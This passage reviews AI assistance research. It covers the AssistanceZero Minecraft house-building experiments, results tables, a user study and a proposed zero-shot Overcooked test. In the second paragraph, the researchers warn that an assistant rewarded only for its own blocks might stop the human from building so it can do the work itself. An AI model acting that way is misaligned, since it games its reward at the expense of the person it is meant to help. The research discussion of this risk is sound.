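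For a fixed human policy, finding the best assistant is a single-agent problem in which part of the state is hidden. Exact solutions are impractical except in tiny cases, and earlier experiments used fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game in Minecraft, where the human builds a particular house and the assistant doesn't know which. The world has 1,100 positions and ten types of block, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1. Placing a block that is correct with probability p earns 2p − 1 points on average, so guessing gains points on average only if the assistant is right more than half the time.

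PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues explained that most of the assistant's block placements are wrong early in training, and that its reward is noisy because it also depends on what the human does. They tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the human from building so that it could do the work itself.

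*AssistanceZero* separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A single network with memory outputs a policy, an estimate of future reward, the probability of each block type at each position, and a prediction of the human's next action. During training, a tree search uses these predictions to simulate possible futures, and the policy learns to imitate the search. The table shows results on new houses with a simulated human.

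| Assistant | House completed | Human's block actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search at deployment | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The trained policy in the last row is relevant to the definition of zero-shot reinforcement learning because it helps with an unfamiliar house without further learning or planning. But its training used the reward function for thousands of other houses, so it can't serve a partner who wants the assistant to dig a tunnel or stay out of the way.

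The assistant also depends on an accurate model of people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 episodes, with a human assistant in half of the episodes. Simulated humans trained only to maximise reward finished at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. Models that only imitated the recordings finished at most 41%. Models that combined imitation with planning finished 75% and still predicted people's actions fairly well, so the researchers used this kind of model to train the final assistant.

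In the study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with the human expert, in random order. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. In several comments, participants praised how AssistanceZero learned from corrections, removing the other wrong blocks after a person removed one or two.

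This is good evidence that an agent can discover a partner's goal and help with it at the same time. It is weaker evidence about asking questions, because the assistant could only move, place or remove blocks, or wait, so it learned from what people did anyway. The participants also worked from a blueprint the researchers had chosen, which gave them a clear, fixed goal, whereas people often bring vague or changing aims to a task.

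### The missing test

None of these agents uses successor features or a forward-backward representation. The zero-shot agents in earlier experiments acted alone, and the agents that worked beside partners had trained on the family of rewards they would meet. The large literature on teamwork may include a test of zero-shot agents with a human partner or in an ad hoc team, but there is no established result.

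Such a test could separate the two roles of a partner. Researchers could record a reward-free log of Overcooked games that includes both players' positions and train a forward-backward agent on it. They could then vary whether the agent is given the partner's true reward or has to infer it, and whether the partner is from the log or new. Worse performance with new partners, even when the agent has the true reward, would suggest that M is wrong, while worse performance with familiar partners when the agent has to infer the reward would suggest that r is wrong. If the partner's wishes differ from the game's score, as with the cook who prefers tomatoes, researchers would need a measure of success other than points.
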